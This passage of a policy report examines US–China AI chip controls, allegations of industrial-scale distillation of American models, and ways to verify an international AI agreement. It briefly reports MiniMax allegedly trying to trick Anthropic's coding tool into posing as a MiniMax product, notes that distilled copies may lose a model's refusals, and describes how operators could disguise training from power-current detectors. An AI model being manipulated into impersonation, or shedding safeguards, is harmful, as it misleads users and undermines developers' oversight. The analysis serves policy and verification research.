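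That estimate for Horinger is rough. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed it. But Colossus 2 keeps growing. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1,475,000 H100s, more than ten times the top of Horinger's range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach about 141,000 in early 2028.

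Huawei has two main problems, and American controls contribute to both. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits, so it fits fewer transistors on each chip than Nvidia's manufacturer does. Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip built that way is not due until 2030. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

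China is four years behind in chips but only months behind in models, partly because Chinese companies still have older Nvidia chips and rent newer ones abroad. The UN panel's count of large AI supercomputers gives the United States about five times China's computing power, a far smaller gap than in new chip production. Chinese developers also train efficiently, learn from published research and, according to Washington, copy American models. If Huawei's output stays so low, the gap in models may eventually widen too, but it had not clearly done so by late 2026.

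It is also uncertain how much of the work Chinese chips can do. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, they already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible. The software for Chinese chips is unreliable and badly documented, which is one reason Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

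### What Chinese companies may buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence and whether to grant one. By late November 2026 the position was roughly as follows.

| A Chinese company wants to | American rule |
|---|---|
| Buy Nvidia's best chips | Banned |
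| Buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip | Possible with a licence |
| Rent advanced chips in another country | The data centre's supplier needs a licence above a certain size |
| Buy the most advanced chipmaking machines | Restricted, with help from the Netherlands and Japan |

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and asked for a 25% share of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns against such sales. Three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100, so by Epoch AI's figures three million would provide about four times the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026.

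The sales barely happened. CSIS wrote in May that no H200s had reportedly reached China. The Commerce Department had licensed some Chinese buyers, but the Chinese Communist Party had restricted purchases. In November Bessent still described "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne. He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

Chinese developers would probably have bought many more H200s if Beijing had let them. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei cannot even satisfy its customers at home. Beijing is accepting a shortage now so that Chinese chipmakers will have guaranteed customers. It may also distrust Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over their suspicion that an earlier chip, the H20, contained a way to track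 it or switch it off.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them. It could pay a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and send its work there over the internet. The chips never entered China, so the rules on physical exports did not clearly apply.

The Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap just before Trump left for Asia. It took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule works by restricting the supply of chips. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China. The same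 applies to customers from several other countries, such as Russia and Iran.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is less than 1% of Horinger's estimated capacity and much too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites, because data centres that share work as one system count together.

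Centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sent there might end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt from this second requirement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Bessent, who leads the AI talks with Beijing, therefore now has considerable influence over chip rules too. He could in principle negotiate about both, though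 he has shown no sign of wanting to.

A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, prompted the move to block China's indirect access to American AI. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that American authorities are investigating whether the company diverted Nvidia chips to China. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had acted too late. Trump suggested that Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. If Trump was right, the desire for good relations with China had been weakening the controls, whereas the usual worry is that controls damage relations.

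### The San Francisco Declaration

In the same week, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect the supply chains behind AI. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the nine as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories want to do more to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that they agreed to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared endeavour.

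All ten belong to Pax Silica, the larger American-led group that the Netherlands joined in June. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts its membership by then at 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, and notes the common criticism that the group is non-binding and unfocused. A smaller pact could be more effective, but the ten don't include the Netherlands, which makes the best chipmaking machines, or Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips. Singapore is in an awkward position because it promised to help guard the technology in the same week that Washington listed it as a place from which chips leak.

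Beijing replied through the state press. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. The article appeared six days after Xi and Trump's friendly meeting in Shenzhen, so Beijing evidently sees no reason to stop complaining when the two presidents are on good terms.

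### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to respond the same way. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over allegations that Chinese companies did it with American models without permission.

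American developers complained before their government did. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Lawfare. In April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made the accusation official in a White House memo. He doubted whether the copied abilities would hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

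On 8 September three American agencies published a much more detailed accusation. They were the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that:

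- the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024
- they had evaded bans on Chinese users through middlemen known as "transfer stations", and had shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers
- Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3
- distillation was the core of these companies' development of AI, and the Chinese government probably knew about it

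The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the charges unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately comment.

#### How good is the evidence?

The agencies give enough detail to suggest that they had real records, probably from the American developers. They list the models that each company copied and the skills it wanted, such as software engineering. They also describe MiniMax trying to trick Anthropic's coding tool into operating as if it were a MiniMax product. But they did not publish the account logs or network data behind their conclusions, so outsiders cannot check the claims.

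Some of the dates also look wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. DeepSeek may have used the newer American models for later versions of V3 and R1, but then the stated period is too short. This is probably careless drafting and does not clear DeepSeek, but it is unfortunate in an official accusation against foreign companies.

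The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI is the hardest to judge. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure how much China's AI sector depends on it. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3, but a small set of well-reasoned answers late in training can improve a model a great deal. DeepSeek and the others have also published original methods that American researchers use. Distillation has very likely helped Chinese developers stay close behind, but the evidence does not establish that they needed it to do so.

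#### What distillation does to the argument about slowing down

If the agencies are right, an American slowdown would hold back China too. A developer that learns mainly by copying could catch up with the last American release, but would find it much harder to go further without a stronger model to copy. On the day of the accusation Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". An official who believed that literally would have little reason to fear that China would overtake the United States during a pause of a few months.

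The usual American argument against slowing down assumes that Chinese developers can continue on their own. They may well be able to, but if so, distillation cannot be as central as the agencies claim. It is more plausible that copying saves Chinese companies time and money, but that they could replace it with slower, more expensive research of their own.

The dispute also hinders safety work. The agencies advised American developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to users they suspect of distillation. A Chinese researcher who used a middleman to test an American model for dangerous abilities could then get altered answers and reach a wrong conclusion. Approved access for testers would solve that problem, but American developers have become less willing to grant access to anyone in China.

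### Has the lead given Washington bargaining power?

In theory, the United States could offer to relax some controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, but nothing in the public record suggests that it has tried. Jamieson Greer said that chip controls did not come up at the Beijing summit in May. When Trump agreed to H200 sales, he asked for money in return. The sales would not have been a strong inducement anyway, since Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying.

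Washington also cannot both trade a control away in negotiations and keep it to preserve the American lead. Amodei has chosen the lead, since he wants to coordinate with Beijing while keeping the controls firmly in place. Bessent apparently has too, as he told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

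An American lead could still help indirectly, if it made Beijing want an agreement that would stop the gap from growing. In the published accounts of the summits, Xi objects to restrictions on China but does not ask for such an agreement or call for limits on American models.

### Has it left more time for safety?

Amodei argues for the controls mostly because a longer lead over China would leave room for a longer American pause. But developers have to choose to use that time for safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is the main example so far of a developer doing so, and competition among American developers discourages longer delays.

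The lead has been more useful for defence. Once an American model can find serious flaws in software, its developer can let banks, hospitals and software companies use it to repair their systems before a Chinese open-weight model gives everyone a similar ability. Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected organisations worked this way. The usual gap would give defenders about seven months, which is a long time for a large technology company but not for a water utility with old equipment. Chinese organisations, which Anthropic left out, may face the same attacks with less preparation.

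### Have the controls pushed Beijing away?

Critics of the controls argue that as long as Washington restricts China's access to chips, Beijing will see safety talks as another way to hold China back. China's protests at the Geneva talks of 2024 support this argument. But the controls did not make talks impossible in 2026. Beijing agreed to the incident channel less than three weeks after the distillation accusation. Xi also welcomed Trump warmly on the day the rental rule took effect, although Ng describes fresh friction over chips in the background.

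MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence about chip controls at the Beijing summit partly to China's progress towards supplying its own chips, which has made it care less about American ones. If so, progress towards self-sufficiency has made it easier to hold the talks.

The controls may still explain why the talks have remained so general. Comparing how the two countries test advanced models would mean discussing what those models can do, and each side has reason to suspect the other of seeking a competitive advantage. It is impossible to separate the effect of the controls from that of other obstacles, such as the dominance of trade negotiators. A better test will come in early 2027. The two countries' trade truce ends on 10 January, and the deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese customers follows about five weeks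 later. If Chinese developers lose a large amount of rented computing power and the governments still finish the incident channel, the critics' argument will look much weaker.

#### The cost of a separate Chinese chip industry

Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, have long argued that they speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Beijing was subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, and its restrictions on H200 purchases suggest that it would continue even if Washington lifted every control. But the controls have given Chinese companies a much stronger reason to support that effort. Before 2022, a developer that could buy the best Nvidia chips had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software.

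This matters for a future agreement because American-designed chips could one day help inspectors see how their owners use them. China's own chips would do so only if Beijing agreed to build in that capability. A data centre in Malaysia full of American chips is also easier for outsiders to observe than one in Inner Mongolia, so the rental rule may push Chinese training runs to places where nobody abroad can see them. Huawei now makes too few chips for this loss of visibility to be large, but the loss will grow if its output does.

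### What open-weight models change

China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models, probably in part because they are short of chips. A company that cannot run its model for millions of customers can still win users by letting them run it on their own computers. Those computers may well use American chips, since Huawei has shelved its chip sales abroad. Chip controls therefore do little to prevent China from spreading its AI to other countries.

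Open-weight releases weaken the case for relying on a lead. Controls can delay a Chinese model with a dangerous ability, but once its developer publishes the weights, criminals anywhere can use it. Distillation adds to the problem for Washington, because abilities that an American company keeps behind safeguards could reappear in a model without them. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports Kratsios's warning that distillers can deliberately strip out security protocols. They may not need to, since copying a model's skill at chemistry does not automatically copy its refusals to help make a weapon.

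Open-weight models are also a problem for critics of the controls. Even if Washington lifted every restriction and Beijing fully trusted it, the models Chinese companies had already published would remain in use. Relaxing the controls might eventually reduce new releases, because companies with enough chips often prefer to sell access to their best models. But it would also make Chinese models stronger, and the companies might keep publishing them to win customers abroad.

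An agreement to test models before publishing their weights would address the danger more directly. It would constrain China more than the United States, because the best American models are closed. Beijing would therefore probably want a concession in return, and access to better chips and the machines to make them would help its developers most.

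## Could anyone check that an agreement on frontier AI was being kept?

Inspectors with access to data centres could already check some promises about frontier AI, mainly those about very large training runs. Checking what the chips are computing without exposing a developer's secrets will take years more engineering. Nobody has a good way to check a promise about how an army uses AI, although Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on human control of military AI.

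### What would inspectors look for?

| Promise | What inspectors would have to establish | Where they would find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announce large training runs | Nobody carried out a large run in secret | Chips, buildings and electricity use |
| Keep training runs below a certain size | The announced runs were as small as the developer claimed, and there were no others | The same places, plus records of what the chips did |
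| Test models before release | The tests were genuine, and customers are using the model that passed them | The model's weights and the test results |
| Keep AI out of a military decision | No such software influenced the decision | Command centres and weapons |

The methods for checking these promises overlap a good deal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into confirming that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is, and that the country isn't hiding any more. To check a promise to announce large runs, inspectors mainly need to search for hidden ones. To check a size limit, they also need to measure the announced runs, because a developer could report a run as a tenth of its true size.

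Inspectors who test a model before release must also make sure that the developer releases the same model. They can compute a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and compare it before and after release. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so Scher and Thiergart suggested testing it in a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets to the other (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). They expected basic versions of this soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government.

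A ban on a military use is the hardest promise to check. Training a frontier model takes an enormous data center, but a military headquarters could run a finished model on a rack or two of computers, in a room that no government would willingly show a rival. Inspectors who got in would learn only what was installed that day, and a software update could change it an hour later. Even if they watched an officer confirm every launch order in an exercise, they wouldn't know whether the officer would have time to question the model's recommendations in a war.

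Researchers have mostly not addressed this problem. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves bans on particular uses of AI, such as in nuclear systems, to future work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

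### How visible is a large training run?

Suppose an agreement covers training runs of 10²⁷ operations or more, about 50 times what GPT-4 took. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that in practice. The run would take

10²⁷ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds

or about 29 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. The same calculation gives much smaller numbers for smaller runs.

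| Operations | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 29 million | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Few places could do the largest of these runs. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, Colossus 2 in Tennessee could finish such a run in about 20 days, while Huawei's Horinger campus would need about a year.

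Satellites would easily find a 400-megawatt site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. In the test the paper relies on, a program that analysed satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. On these figures, satellites should find the site of a 10²⁶ run but could well miss a run of 10²⁵, the size at which the EU's heavier duties begin.

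An overhead photograph of a data centre, however, can't show what the chips inside are doing. A data centre used to answer customers' questions can look the same as one used to train a new model. Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly falls at night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, and inspectors would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

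#### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵. The developer would need only about 4,500 of the same chips and 6 megawatts of power, too little for satellites to detect reliably. With chips two and a half times as fast, it would need about 1,800.

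A developer can also use fewer chips at once by training for longer. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 8,000 chips if it is spread over a year. Scher and Thiergart add that improvements in distributed training, which divides a run among several sites, could make it necessary to monitor quite small data centres.

Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but inspectors would then have to watch many more places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, contains a draft treaty that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring from 10²². A developer could do a 10²⁴-operation run in 100 days with 290 chips. No satellite would find so few chips, so the treaty would depend on tracking the chips themselves.

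### The proposed methods

#### Chip registers and location checks

A register would list every AI chip from the factory onwards, with its owner and location. New chips are easier to track than those already sold, because few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others but might still leave about a million unaccounted for, more than three times as many as the 10²⁷ run needs.

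A location check can show whether a chip is still at its registered location. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that these checks, backed by physical inspections, would produce useful leads at a feasible cost, but that policymakers have given too little attention to their shortcomings. One weakness is that anyone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity could make another device answer in its place.

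Location tracking for chips is nearly ready. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require some form of it. Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could do it, although the industry's trade association had called the idea "potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia went some way towards it voluntarily, and cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips will have to run its tracking software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

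Location checks reveal only roughly where a chip is, not what it is being used for. But Washington wants them so that it can enforce its export controls, and they do not cover Huawei's chips. A register meant to support a US–China agreement would need to include Chinese chips too.

#### Inspecting data centres

Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This would be enough to show that a site had too few chips for a banned run. If inspectors could not establish what some chips were being used for, they could ask the operator to switch them off and then confirm that they stayed off.

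The largest data centres have more than enough chips for a banned run and good commercial reasons to own them, so counting the chips there reveals very little about whether a banned run is taking place. Inspections also reveal more secrets than location checks do. Visitors can learn how a company arranges, cools and connects its machines, and they stand close to the computers that hold the model weights. Governments could agree in advance on the inspectors' route and equipment, but the more tightly the host controls a visit, the less likely inspectors are to find a violation.

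#### Recomputing part of a training run

Developers routinely save snapshots of a model during training. If they also kept the data and code that they used between snapshots, inspectors could pick some intervals at random, repeat the computation and see whether it led to the next snapshot. Inspectors would not have to repeat the whole run. If a developer had falsified a fraction *f* of the intervals, checking *k* of them would expose at least one with a probability of

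1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With 1% of the intervals falsified and 300 checked, that is about 95%.

The developer would also have to account for how its chips were used. Suppose inspectors confirm what 100,000 chips did for 95% of a 100-day period. The remaining 5% is 500,000 chip-days, enough for a secret training run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, almost as large as GPT-4's. Inspectors could therefore use these records to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations at that site, but not one of 10²⁵.

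Recomputation gives strong evidence, but it needs the model, the data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. It also needs computers that both governments trust not to leak those secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, proposes repeating the work on several sets of chips, which each side would have its own reasons to trust. The operators would keep these chips off outside networks and wipe their memory afterwards.

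Engineers have begun to build systems for checking compliance. Amodo, a hardware company, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is preparing a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Because Amodo has an interest in promoting the field, the failures published from Lucid's testbed will be more informative than Amodo's own optimistic claims.

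#### Monitoring networks and power

A network tap is a device on a data centre's cables that records what passes through them. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could add taps to any existing AI data centre, on either its external connection or its internal links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes storing only fingerprints of the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The fingerprints would not reveal the contents, but inspectors could use them to tell whether the developer had altered any records it later had to hand over.

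Inspectors could learn something about whether chips are training a model from the amount of data passing between them. During training, groups of chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. Once the model is finished, separate copies can answer customers without exchanging data with each other. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two connected machines. Training sent about a gigabyte a second, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second, a hundred thousand times less. A limit of one megabyte a second still allowed the machines to generate text, images and video but made training impractically slow. However, the experiment used only four chips, and loading a model onto the machines briefly exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard new training methods that need less communication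 as the main threat to their approach.

Inspectors can also look for clues in a chip's electric current, which they can measure without seeing the model, the data or the code. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering questions. A detector built only from recordings of this permitted work then checked for anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Two other studies built detectors from examples of training, and some of these missed more than half of the training when operators disguised it in a way those examples didn't include.

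Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held for each chip in a data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine the signals before investigating. The detector can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted patterns, because the detector then learns to treat training as normal.

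These methods are promising but still at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested whether such classifiers work against deliberate evasion. Kimpson's experiment is a good start, but it used one chip and a tiny model, and its operator did not adapt to the detector.

#### Interviews and whistleblowers

Many people work on a frontier model, and any of them could report a violation. Suppose 200 people know about a secret run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If each has only a 0.1% chance, it falls to 18%. But a government that chooses loyal staff and threatens their families lowers everyone's chance of reporting at once.

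Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and among the methods governments could use soonest. Inspectors could question engineers separately about the same project and compare their answers. A narrow reporting channel need not expose any model or code, but a government may struggle to tell a foreign whistleblower programme from an attempt to recruit spies. The method would probably work better in the United States than in China, which would make Washington reluctant to rely on it.

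#### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can combine satellite images, intercepted messages, purchase records and human sources without the other country's permission. They already do this for weapons programmes, so no new institution is needed. This is also the only method discussed here that a government can use on undeclared sites without anyone's cooperation.

An agency that finds evidence of a violation may have to reveal how it knows in order to convince other countries. If it does not, the accused government can deny everything. This is roughly what happened with the American accusation of September 2026 about copied models, which Beijing dismissed.

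### What nuclear inspectors built and what they missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and the treaty that requires most countries to accept its nuclear inspections took effect in 1970. For the next two decades, the inspectors mainly checked the sites and materials that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had visited regularly. Their accounts of the declared material had been broadly correct, but Iraq had done the secret work in other buildings.

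In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules. In countries that accept them, inspectors get wider access and more information about undeclared activities. Even so, an Iranian opposition group was the first to publicly reveal the enrichment plant at Natanz, in 2002. In 2003, after talks with the United States and Britain, Libya gave up a secret weapons programme that inspectors had also not found.

North Korea was a different sort of failure. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples there and found that they did not match the government's account of its plutonium. The inspectors had caught the discrepancy early, but other countries could not agree on an effective response, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

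AI inspectors would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because a frontier training run needs far more electricity and equipment than a small enrichment plant and so should be easier to detect. But they would also have a serious disadvantage, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Advances in physics have not much reduced the amount of plutonium a country needs to make a bomb, which the IAEA puts at roughly 8 kilograms.

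A treaty on nuclear tests is a closer parallel to a limit on training runs. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons. They then argued for years about whether distant earthquake sensors could measure the size of an explosion accurately enough. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. The treaty took effect in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

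AI verification might not take as long. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building special monitoring hardware. Scher and Thiergart similarly thought that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. But if the forecasts of November 2026 are roughly right, even a few years is too long for the systems that worry people most. Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to begin with visits, interviews and intelligence, which reveal more secrets and provide weaker evidence of compliance.

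### Would imperfect checks be enough?

Sceptics argue that a country determined to cheat would use a site the inspectors did not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that nobody could confidently rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal. A site at the upper end of that range could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. Most of the engineering work on verification does not address this problem. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, for example, proposes a system for monitoring known data centres and calls hidden ones "very important", but leaves them out of its scope.

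The other main objection is that inspectors could be spies. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, so Chinese officials would have good reason to worry. American developers would also worry, because a stolen copy of their weights might be worth more to Beijing than the agreement. Baker and colleagues accept that badly designed verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran it. Harack replies in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could let states and firms prove that they are following the rules without exposing their secrets. For now, location checks and current sensors come closer to this than recomputation does.

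Inspectors need not catch every violation, and this is the best answer to the argument about hidden sites. In the two-player game with the invented payoffs, a one-in-three chance of being caught in time was enough to deter a player from cheating. Several weak methods together can reach that level. If three methods each had a 20% chance of detecting a secret run and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 49%. Baker and colleagues recommend layers of largely independent checks for this reason. However, a state that hid its chips well would probably also choose its staff carefully, so the failures would not be fully independent and the true figure would be somewhat lower.

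Combining methods also produces more false alarms. The two governments would need a way to ask about a suspicious reading before treating it as a violation, and they could use the incident channel for this if it worked. They would also have to decide in advance how to respond to a proven violation, or they could repeat the experience with North Korea.

How well an agreement could be checked depends on what it promises. A duty to announce runs of 10²⁷ operations could probably be checked, because a secret run would need a huge supply of chips and electricity and a large staff for months. A ban on runs of 10²⁴ operations would be very hard to enforce without control over nearly every AI chip in the world. The chance of detecting a broken promise about military decisions may be so low that a country would honor the promise only out of its own interest in keeping control.

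Some Chinese and Western experts have started to work on these questions together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad aims into checkable claims, and how the two countries could develop the tools in a way that both trust. They are outside experts and cannot commit either government. A practical next step would be a small version of the 1988 experiment, with American and Chinese engineers trying their instruments on a training run in each country. If each run produced an open-weight model that its developer already planned to publish, neither side would have to show the other its best work.
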